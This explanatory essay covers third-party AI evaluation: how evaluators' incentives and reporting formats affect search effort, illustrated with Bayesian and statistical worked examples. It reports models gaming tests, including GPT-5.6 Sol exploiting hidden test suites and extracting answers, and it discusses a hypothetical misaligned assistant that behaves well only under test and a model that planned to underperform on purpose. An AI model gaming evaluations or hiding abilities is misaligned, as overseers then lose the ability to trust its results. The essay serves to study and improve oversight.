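# How third-party AI evaluators' incentives and reporting formats shape the diligence of their search

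## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and what their reports contain

In third-party AI evaluation, people outside the company that builds an AI system examine the system or the company and report on it to others. The developer builds the system, the evaluator examines it, and the principal, as economists call it, relies on the report to decide something. The principal might be a regulator, a board, an insurer or the public. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards, and the principal usually has to trust that they looked hard. An evaluator's incentives affect how hard it looks, and the format in which it has to report does too, though less obviously.

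### One engagement, from contract to published report

In June 2026, the US nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it remote access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, which has neither content filters nor a trained tendency to refuse. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI also provided a set-up guide and written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

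METR then ran the model on its suite of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on that set-up. In one task it packed exploits into its interim submissions to expose a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based on other benchmark scores that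 OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's text before publication. The two sides informally understood that the review was only about confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or soften its tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight.

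The principal had little part in this case. Access and approval were matters between OpenAI and METR, and the people who might act on the result saw it only once it was finished. A principal can also hire the evaluators itself. The European Commission did this when it put out a tender for technical help with AI safety under the EU's AI Act. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to SecureBio, a consortium member.

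### The evaluators and what they examine

Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. METR is among the most prominent. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It mainly studies what AI systems can do over long tasks when no human directs each step. METR mostly works with the developer's cooperation. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of its model evaluations, twelve of which were partnerships. METR did the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement.

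Apollo Research, in the UK, tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goal while hiding this from the people in charge of it. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn said one reason to want outside evaluators is that, without hard constraints, a company in a race can easily persuade itself to cut its testing a little short. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. SecureBio, another nonprofit, specialises in biology.

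The best-known government evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both test some models before release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Commercial firms are newer to the work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has taken on Faculty, the consulting company Accenture's AI business, as an evaluator. Six staff from METR, another outside evaluator, now work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's.

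These evaluators examine roughly four areas, which are capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and company practice, and a single engagement can cover several of them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of both capabilities and safeguards. SecureBio tested capabilities first, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off so that the testers could see what the model was able to do. The model scored 68% on a test of biology that only a handful of specialists know, about nine points above its predecessor. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, where the best models refuse over 90%. Behaviour covers what a model tends to do unasked, and includes METR's examples of cheating and Apollo's tests for scheming.

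Evaluators can assess a company's practices without access to its models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares developers' safety work. For instance, it credits OpenAI with strong external testing and urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

### Producing facts and judging evidence

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues in a post on third-party risk assessment that people keep conflating two different activities, fact generation and evidence analysis. Fact generation, in his account, means testing something to learn what nobody knew before, such as whether a model can complete a given attack. It includes dangerous-capability tests and security break-in tests. Evidence analysis means assessing whether facts that mostly come from the developer support the developer's conclusion, as in a review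 of a company's own risk report. Shlegeris suspects that outsiders will need to generate only a small share of the facts that matter, with the company reporting the rest, and he sees little reason for one organisation to do both jobs.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, a process very different from running a test suite. According to METR, Anthropic answered written questions, made key employees available for interviews, and supplied internal documents, including an unredacted draft of its own staff's critical review.

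Diligence takes different forms for testers and reviewers. A tester can search harder by trying more attacks, building better tools, or reading more of the transcripts. A reviewer can ask for documents the developer did not offer, or follow up on answers that do not quite fit. A reviewer who reads only what the developer provides could produce a report that looks competent but misses anything those documents leave out.

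### Four forms of report

A verdict is the barest form. In its February 2026 risk report Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* came to a short answer: the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR gave reasons and described its process in an appendix, but a board member in a hurry could take away the one line. (The line is about Anthropic's argument. A weak argument can have a true conclusion.)

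Some evaluators report scores or grades. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI rated companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for exemplary implementation. Readers can use such scores to compare companies, and companies may dispute the results. Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's previous round. When Meta overtook it, DeepMind objected that the rating left out some of its safety efforts.

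An evaluator can also list its findings one by one. The manual part of SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, is mostly such a list. Three specialists with doctorates spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions and recorded specific behaviours. They found, for example, that the model was generally cautious but that a harmless-sounding framing sometimes weakened its refusals. In the automated tests, the model sometimes declined a task and then completed part of it.

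The longest form is the narrative risk report, in which the evaluator assembles many kinds of evidence into an argument about how dangerous a situation is. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR assessed whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down.

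Real reports mix these forms. The one on GPT-5.6 Sol contained three scores, some itemised examples and a judgement about a threshold.

### Effort that nobody else can see

The reporting format is the set of statements that an evaluator may or must make, from a pass or fail to a full record of the work. A finding is a flaw shown by evidence that others can check, such as a transcript they can reproduce. For example, when the UK institute tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, which is a way of getting past the safeguards that works across many requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that this took them six hours. OpenAI says it has since dealt with the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration.

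If the experts had stopped after five hours, they might well have had nothing to report, and a reader would have had no obvious way to tell whether the safeguard was sound or the search was too short. Search effort here means how hard an evaluator looks, measured as the chance that it finds a serious flaw if there is one. Effort that the principal cannot observe, and so cannot reward directly, is hidden effort, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The evaluator does all the work of the sixth hour, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

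Whether the evaluator puts in that hour depends partly on its stake, which is what it gains or loses from the content of its report. The obvious stakes are fees and funding, but others are future access, reputation and the evaluator's own view of how dangerous AI is. METR has been unusually open about this, writing in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected how it designed the exercise.

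It is hard to see how much effort an inspector has made in any field, and AI makes it harder. A language model accepts any text, and an agent can take thousands of actions, so nobody can list every place a flaw might be and check each one. The systems are also probabilistic, as Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence stressed at a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), and this makes harms and their causes hard to identify. Models may even behave better when they detect a test. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

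A precise number does not prove that an evaluation was careful. An evaluator who never checked the GPT-5.6 Sol runs for cheating would have arrived at the figure of more than 270 hours, and a reader who saw only that figure could not have known that the evaluator had skipped this check.

Confidentiality prevents the usual remedy, a second look by someone else. Outsiders cannot rerun a test on a pre-release model with its filters off. The evidence behind a conclusion may also be secret, as in METR's latest assessment. METR used about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with employees to conclude that the company's models were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (November 2026). Anthropic's redactions limited how detailed METR's estimates could be. In a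 statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish plausibly defended the redactions as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster, but acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check.

AI evaluation has no settled procedure that a principal could check an evaluator's work against. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher then at Google DeepMind and a former penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems), told the Stanford HAI workshop that his old job had set rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when, while his work on AI was ad hoc. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes two standards that have appeared since. STREAM covers what companies should share to show that their evaluations were rigorous, and AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency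 of third-party evaluations. AISI also announced that the international network of government institutes has completed its first guidance on best practice. All of this is voluntary, and evaluators told NPR that there is still no standard for what a report includes or leaves out.

Assessments also vary in purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists confirming a company's claims, adding an independent method and supplying missing expertise. An evaluator brought in to confirm claims could do the job properly without ever searching for a flaw the company had not thought of.

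AEF-1 does make some facts public. SecureBio used it to disclose that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, although OpenAI had agreed to five. The standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. From this disclosure, readers learn the maximum time the testers could have spent with the model, but not how well they used it. A regulator or insurer can rarely watch the testers work, but it may be able to specify what a report must contain before relying on it. This raises the question of what such a principal can achieve through the design of the report.

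## What a report of nothing found proves when effort is hidden

A null report is one in which the evaluator found no serious flaw. Its worth depends on how hard the evaluator looked, and a principal needs some idea of that worth before it can decide what to ask for in a report.

### A worked example

Suppose that one AI system in five has a serious flaw, so the prior chance of a flaw, p, is 0.2. An evaluator searches with effort e, the chance that it finds the flaw if there is one. Among 1,000 such systems, 200 have the flaw. An evaluator with e = 0.8 finds 160 of the flaws and misses 40. It writes null reports on those 40 systems and on the 800 sound ones, so about 5% of its 840 null reports concern a flawed system. An evaluator with e = 0.2 finds only 40 flaws and misses 160, so about 17% of its 960 null reports concern a flawed system.

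The general formula comes from Bayes' rule:

chance of a flaw after a null report = p(1 − e) / (1 − pe)

The numerator is the chance that a flaw exists and the evaluator misses it, and the denominator is the chance of a null report for any reason. With no search at all (e = 0), the chance of a flaw after a null report stays at 20%, and with a perfect search it falls to zero.

Both evaluators would write that they found no serious flaw. Suppose the principal approves a system only if the chance of a flaw is 10% or less. Setting the formula equal to 0.1 and solving for e gives a minimum of 5/9, or about 0.56. The first evaluator's null reports easily meet this standard and the second's don't, but the principal can't tell which reports justify approval because they are worded the same.

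The principal can do no better than use the average effort. If half of all evaluators are careful (e = 0.8) and half are careless (e = 0.2), average effort is 0.5 and the chance of a flaw after a null report is about 11%. The principal then turns down every system, including those that a careful evaluator examined. If 60% are careful, the chance drops to 9.9% and the principal approves every system with a null report, including those that a careless evaluator examined. A careful evaluator gets no credit for its care in either case. Whether it stays careful anyway depends on its pay, access and mission, but here e is taken as given.

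The required effort also depends on the principal's prior. With a prior of 5%, the principal would approve without reading any report, and with a prior of 50%, it would need e to be about 0.89. People disagree a lot about the prior for frontier AI, so two principals could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same null report, even if both knew e.

### Why a finding needs less trust

Unlike a report of nothing found, a finding that others can reproduce from the evaluator's transcript raises the chance of a flaw to roughly 100%, whatever e was. This holds even if the evaluator was lazy and lucky, or dislikes the developer. When the UK's AI Security Institute found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI could try the jailbreak itself. The experts took six hours to find it, but it would have proved just as much if they had taken six minutes.

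A reader can check a null report only by repeating the whole search. The principal starts with odds of 1 to 4 that there is a flaw, and a null report multiplies those odds by 1 − e, where e is the probability that the search would have found a flaw if one existed. If the principal has no idea what e is, it can't tell how much to lower the odds.

When the evidence behind a conclusion is confidential, as with much of what METR sees inside Anthropic, outside readers have to take reports of a problem on trust as well as reports of nothing found. The developer can still check a reported problem against its own records, and it has a strong reason to do so if the finding is wrong.

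### What a clean test can rule out

Even an evaluator who does everything possible faces a statistical limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this limit for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The simplest case is a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts. If the model answers each prompt harmfully with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that n prompts produce no harmful answers is (1 − f)^n.

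AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model with a failure rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174, would give 520 clean answers in a row only 5% of the time. An evaluator who sees 520 clean answers can therefore exclude, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above 0.57%. (Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation of this limit.) A model with that failure rate would still give more than 5,000 harmful answers to a million such requests. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes nearly 30,000.

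To apply these numbers to the running example, suppose a flaw appears on a fraction f of prompts. Running n independent prompts is then a search with e = 1 − (1 − f)^n. The table below keeps the prior of 20% and the approval limit of 10%.

| How often the flaw shows itself | Chance that all 520 prompts miss it | Chance of a flaw after 520 clean answers | Clean answers needed to get down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
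| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 81 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 13% | 811 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 19% | 8,109 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 20% | 81,093 |

The benchmark's 520 prompts are more than enough to detect a flaw that shows up once in a hundred prompts. But if the flaw shows up once in ten thousand, the principal learns almost nothing about whether it exists from a report of nothing found, even if the evaluator ran every prompt and checked each answer twice.

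Kaur generalises this into an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds between two hypotheses on a given testing budget. Kaur compares a model that fails at some elevated rate with one that fails half as often, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. These two models are harder to tell apart than the hypotheses in the running example, which are that a flaw exists or that it doesn't. If the elevated rate is 1%, an evaluator needs 138 prompts with no failures to halve the odds that the model is the worse one, and 458 to cut them tenfold. If the rate is 0.1%, the tenfold cut takes 4,602.

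The standard of proof should depend on the stakes. In Kaur's example, a regulator who thinks both hypotheses equally likely and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay should want the odds that the release is unsafe cut a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. With a maximum of 100,000 prompts, no clean run can even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Rescoring or repackaging the same answers doesn't raise the limit on how much a clean run can prove. A stricter scoring rule might, because counting borderline answers makes the event more common and so easier to detect.

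Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because hardly anyone has measured those rates. Kaur also says the mathematics isn't new, and its core dates from a 1983 medical paper. But the practical conclusion seems right: if a harm might be that rare, a bigger benchmark won't settle the matter and the principal needs some other kind of evidence.

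The contrast between findings and null reports holds when the question is whether a model can do something at all, because one reproduced example answers it. By the same analysis, a single failure may be weaker evidence than a clean run when the question is how often the model fails. With 520 prompts, the two carry equal weight if the worse model's failure rate is about 0.13%. If that rate is 0.01%, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is the worse one, while a clean run lowers them by less than 3%. If it is 1%, a clean run cuts the odds about fourteenfold, and exactly one failure cuts them nearly sevenfold because the worse model would have failed about five times.

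Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than that single failure. Evaluators who publish only their success rate against unsafe models therefore don't give readers enough to interpret a failed campaign. An evaluator can estimate the 90%, which is e in the running example, by trying the campaign on a model known to have the flaw. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

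Evaluators can also easily overstate the number of trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. Benchmark prompts often come from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. An evaluator short of time could reach a large total by paraphrasing prompts, and a reader who saw only the total wouldn't know. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials, and none with a measure of how strongly the trials were correlated.

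### Models that behave differently under test

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use a small example to show how much depends on that assumption. A company builds a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned, meaning here that it would prefer to slip security holes into the code it writes. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 tasks only if none of the tests finds a problem.

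They start with what they call a naïve safety case (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm). Suppose a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, at random. It would then pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 attempts, so the company can be nearly certain after a clean run that the assistant is not misaligned.

Now suppose the assistant can tell a test from a real task and cares only about what happens after release. It behaves perfectly in all 1,000 tests and writes insecure code afterwards. Aligned and misaligned assistants pass equally often, so the odds stay at 50:50. In the running example, e is zero however many tests the company runs. The evaluator may have worked very hard without changing the chance of detection.

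If the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, the tests regain some of their value as evidence, because a misaligned assistant has to choose one rate of bad behaviour for both. In the simplest version, where it gains nothing from release unless it misbehaves, its best choice is to misbehave on about one task in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it writes about ten insecure pieces of code, compared with a hundred in the naïve case. A clean run leaves the chance of misalignment at about 27%, compared with one in 20,000 in the naïve case.

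More tests don't improve that 27%. With 10,000 tests the assistant would misbehave a tenth as often and still pass 37% of the time. The extra tests would reduce the damage, to about one insecure piece of code. Kovařík and colleagues warn against relying on this result, because a real system might find harmful acts that the evaluator can't recognise, or might sometimes detect with certainty that it is no longer in a test.

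If real tasks often contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, a misaligned assistant can behave well until it sees one, and testing will not detect the misalignment. If instead tests are often recognizable as tests and real tasks rarely show that they are real, the assistant will treat the absence of any sign as a hint that it has been released. It may then misbehave in the more realistic tests, where the evaluator can catch it. So an evaluator might do better to put its effort into making tests realistic than into running more of them, although a principal would find realism harder to measure than the number of tests.

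How far current models do this is a separate, empirical question. The paper's evidence on real systems stops in mid-2025. In its clearest example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet read during a test that a high biology score would prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that it was probably being tested for honesty and submitted the right ones. It recognised a test and adjusted its behaviour, though in this case for the better.

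When a model may be hiding abilities, a positive finding is more reliable than a null report. The model can make a null report worthless by hiding an ability, but it can't easily fake one it lacks, so a tester who gets it to complete a dangerous task has shown that it can do that task.

### Food inspectors and their schedules

The careful and careless evaluators in the running example are invented. In food safety, many real inspectors fill in the same form many times, so researchers can measure whether their effort varies behind identical paperwork. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied whether when an inspection falls in the inspector's day affects how many violations the inspector reports.

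Their data cover 12,017 inspections of 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey, between 2007 and 2015. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same business, which controls for lasting differences in how strict inspectors are and how clean kitchens are. They also assumed that inspectors sometimes miss violations but don't invent them, since an inspector needs evidence to cite one. On that assumption, if an inspector cites fewer violations for reasons unrelated to the kitchen's condition, the search was less thorough.

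The *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* gives the effect sizes. For each hour inspectors had already spent inspecting that day, they cited 3.73% fewer violations in the next inspection and finished it 3.1% faster. When an inspection might run past their usual finishing time, they cited 5.0% fewer violations and finished 4.3% faster. After visiting a business whose record had clearly worsened, they cited about 8% more violations at the next, unrelated one.

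Most of the lapses involved noncritical violations, the only kind for which the end-of-shift effect appeared. The effect of hours already worked was 4.3% for noncritical violations and 2.9% for critical ones, which lead more directly to illness, but the evidence for the 2.9% figure is weaker.

The result does not seem to come from inspectors saving the easy visits for late in the day. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), an earlier version of the study by Ibanez and Toffel, found that businesses with worse records were visited very slightly later, which would work against the result. The end-of-shift effect is less secure, because it lost statistical significance when they controlled for each hour of the day. They also found no sign that the length of inspectors' written comments on violations changed with the schedule, so a supervisor reading the forms would have seen slightly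 fewer violations and nothing to suggest that the inspector was tired.

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found a larger gap in Florida, where inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. This is partly because inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. But restaurants also learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things, so the 27% isn't purely a difference in effort.

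These differences are small next to the gap between e = 0.8 and e = 0.2. If AI evaluators tired at the same rate, and detection fell in proportion to citations, three hours of earlier work would lower an evaluator's e from 0.8 to about 0.71. The chance of a flaw after a null report would rise from about 5% to 7%, and the principal would still be right to approve. An evaluator who started the day at 0.6 would drop to about 0.54, just below the 5/9 that the principal needs to approve. Automated tests don't get tired, so the comparison applies mainly to the parts of an evaluation that people do by hand, such as reading transcripts and inventing new attacks.

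## How pay, access and mission affect how hard an evaluator looks

The running example has so far taken search effort, e, as given. But evaluators choose e, and their choice depends on how much more a finding is worth to them than a null report.

### The evaluator's choice

Suppose an evaluator gains a if it writes a null report and the principal approves the system, and b if it reports a flaw that others can verify. These payoffs include everything the evaluator cares about, from money and future work to a clear conscience. Searching costs it ce²/2, so each further step in thoroughness costs more than the one before. The evaluator finds a flaw with probability pe, the chance that there is one multiplied by the chance that the search catches it. It therefore expects

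pe × b + (1 − pe) × a − ce²/2

As e rises, the expected reward grows at the rate p(b − a) and the cost grows at the rate ce. The evaluator does best where the two rates are equal:

e = p(b − a) / c

If b is no greater than a, the evaluator does best by not searching at all. (However large the reward, e can't go above 1.)

With p still at 0.2 and c set at 0.1, the formula becomes e = 2(b − a), so b must exceed a by about 0.28 for the evaluator to reach the 5/9 that the principal needs. If one unit is $1 million, a search with e = 5/9 costs the evaluator about $15,400, but it will search that hard only if a finding is worth about $278,000 more to it than a null report. The gap has to be so large because the evaluator finds something in only one engagement in nine, and because the last part of the search is the most expensive.

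Getting an evaluator to report honestly takes a much smaller reward than getting it to search. An evaluator that has already found a flaw and could hide it will report it as long as b is at least equal to a, so the principal only has to make sure that a finding doesn't leave the evaluator worse off. But at b = a the evaluator has no reason to search. A principal who removes every conflict of interest and does nothing else could therefore end up with an evaluator that truthfully reports whatever it happens to notice but doesn't look for flaws.

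The formula assumes that the principal approves every system with a null report. A suspicious principal can get more effort by approving only some of them. If a and b are both 0.5 and the principal approves 44% of null reports, a null report is worth 0.22 to the evaluator on average, and the gap returns to 0.28. The principal would then reject more than half of the systems that passed, most of them sound, which is hard to justify to their developers. Selective approval also works only on evaluators who care about approval.

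### What evaluators stand to gain or lose

A flat fee, which the developer pays whatever the report contains, adds the same amount to a and b and so has no effect on e. The hope of another contract can affect e, because an evaluator may expect a null report to help it get rehired, which raises a. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The two sets of ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

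AI evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Epoch AI, a research institute that built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI, gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also receives money from AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support Us*. The formula doesn't settle this disagreement, because refusing fees removes one reason to please the developer, but fees that don't depend on the result can pay for staff and tools, which lower c.

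An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still have an incentive to keep its access to their models. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free tokens (units of model use that companies would otherwise charge for) in its evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes, METR's founder, once listed this free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives. She also listed its openness to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR can no longer accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

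METR can't do without access so easily. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older post, says that expanding METR's evaluation work depends partly on whether companies are keen to work with it and give it the access it needs. A developer that dislikes a report can be less willing to work with METR the next time.

Access also makes search easier, so its overall effect could go either way. Suppose b = 0.3 and a = 0. An evaluator without the developer's help might have c = 0.2, which gives e = 0.3. Free access that halves c would double e to 0.6. But if the fear of losing that access raises a to 0.15, e falls back to 0.3, and the evaluator would be no more likely to find the flaw than it was without access, despite having better tools.

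Shares in the developer raise *a* more directly, because a finding that delays a release could cost the shareholder money. The effect of hoping for a later job at a developer is less clear. Barnes mentions that soaring pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit, and some evaluators' staff presumably hope to earn that pay themselves. They might avoid embarrassing a future employer. But a tester who finds a clever jailbreak also shows a skill that developers pay for, so the hope of a later job could raise *b* as well as *a*.

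Philanthropic funding probably raises b in most cases. METR lists a wide range of donors, including The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. With so many donors, no single one needs to approve of any particular report, but people who fund an organisation that warns about AI risk are likely to value warnings. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, which Anton Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new, adds that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for governments to use evaluations. A finding that alarms policymakers therefore helps the evaluator's allies and could bring the evaluator more work.

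Reputation for accuracy works through the flaws an evaluator misses. Suppose a missed flaw comes to light later with probability d and costs the evaluator L when it does. The best choice of effort becomes

e = p(b − a + dL) / c

An evaluator with b = a would now search, and it would reach 5/9 if dL were about 0.28. If only one missed flaw in ten became known, L would have to be about 2.8, or $2.8 million in the money version of the example, which is a lot for a small nonprofit to lose over one report. Reputation is therefore a strong incentive where failures are visible and easy to trace to the evaluator, as when a bridge falls down soon after an inspection, but a weak one where a developer quietly fixes the flaw or changes the model so much that nobody can tell whether the evaluator should have caught it.

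Finally, an evaluator may want to warn people. METR describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about AI capabilities and risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it says the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. Staff who took the job for that reason value finding a verified danger, whatever the effect on the organisation's finances. This raises b and may also raise dL, because they would feel a missed flaw as a personal failure even if nobody blamed them.

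Nobody outside an evaluator can add up these stakes precisely, but even a rough total would help the principal. In the running example, b exceeds a by 0.4 for the careful evaluator (e = 0.8) and by 0.1 for the careless one (e = 0.2). The principal can't see effort, but if it knew these gaps, it could work out how much evidence each evaluator's null report provides. This is a good reason to want evaluators to disclose their interests, even if nobody suspects them of lying.

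The formula also leaves out concessions an evaluator makes when designing an exercise. METR admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected how it designed the exercise for the Frontier Risk Report. An evaluator can search as hard as it likes within limits it accepted to keep a developer friendly, and no one could detect the concession from how hard it searched.

### Evaluators who hope to find danger

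There is a respectable case for hiring evaluators who have a stake in finding danger, even though such a stake looks like a bias. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked in *Advocates* (1999) why courts and other institutions so often rely on people who each argue for one side rather than on a single neutral investigator.

In a simplified version of their argument, there may be a case for changing a decision in each of two opposite directions. Investigating either case costs k and turns up evidence for it with probability x. If evidence turns up on both sides, or on neither, the principal leaves things as they are. The principal can't observe the investigations, so it can reward investigators only based on the decision.

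Suppose that investigating one side finds evidence with probability x = 0.4 and costs k = $10,000. A neutral investigator who is rewarded whenever the decision is to change something earns the reward with probability 0.4 after investigating one side and 0.48 after investigating both. The second investigation adds only 0.08 because evidence on one side often cancels evidence on the other. The reward has to be $125,000 to make the second investigation worthwhile, so the principal pays $60,000 on average for $20,000 of work. Suppose instead that two advocates each earn a reward only if their own side wins. Investigating raises each advocate's chance of winning from zero to 0.24, so a reward of about $41,700 is enough, and the principal pays the two of them a total of $20,000 on average. If x is 0.5 or more, no reward can get the neutral investigator to investigate both sides. A neutral investigator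 who found evidence on both sides would also gain by hiding the evidence for one of them.

For AI, the evaluator would argue that the system is dangerous, and the developer would argue that it is safe. This is roughly what already happens when a developer publishes a case for release and METR reviews it. But the developer knows far more about the system and can often decide what the evaluator sees.

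*Opinions as Incentives* (2009), by Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at differences in belief. In their model, an adviser wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different view of the facts, and can withhold evidence but can't fake it. An adviser who disagrees works harder to find evidence, partly because they expect it to prove them right and partly because they know the decision-maker will be suspicious if they report nothing. But such an adviser is also more likely to withhold evidence that goes against their own view. Che and Kartik find that the decision-maker still does best with an adviser who disagrees somewhat.

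The formula for effort shows the first of these effects. If b exceeds a by 0.15, an evaluator who shares the principal's view that p is 0.2 chooses e = 0.3, while one who thinks p is 0.4 chooses e = 0.6. Evaluators who worry more about AI than the public does may therefore search harder simply because they expect to find something.

A bias toward finding flaws also does less damage than a bias against finding them, because others can check a finding much more easily than a null report. A null report from an evaluator who badly wants to find flaws is unusually convincing, because the evaluator would have much preferred to report some.

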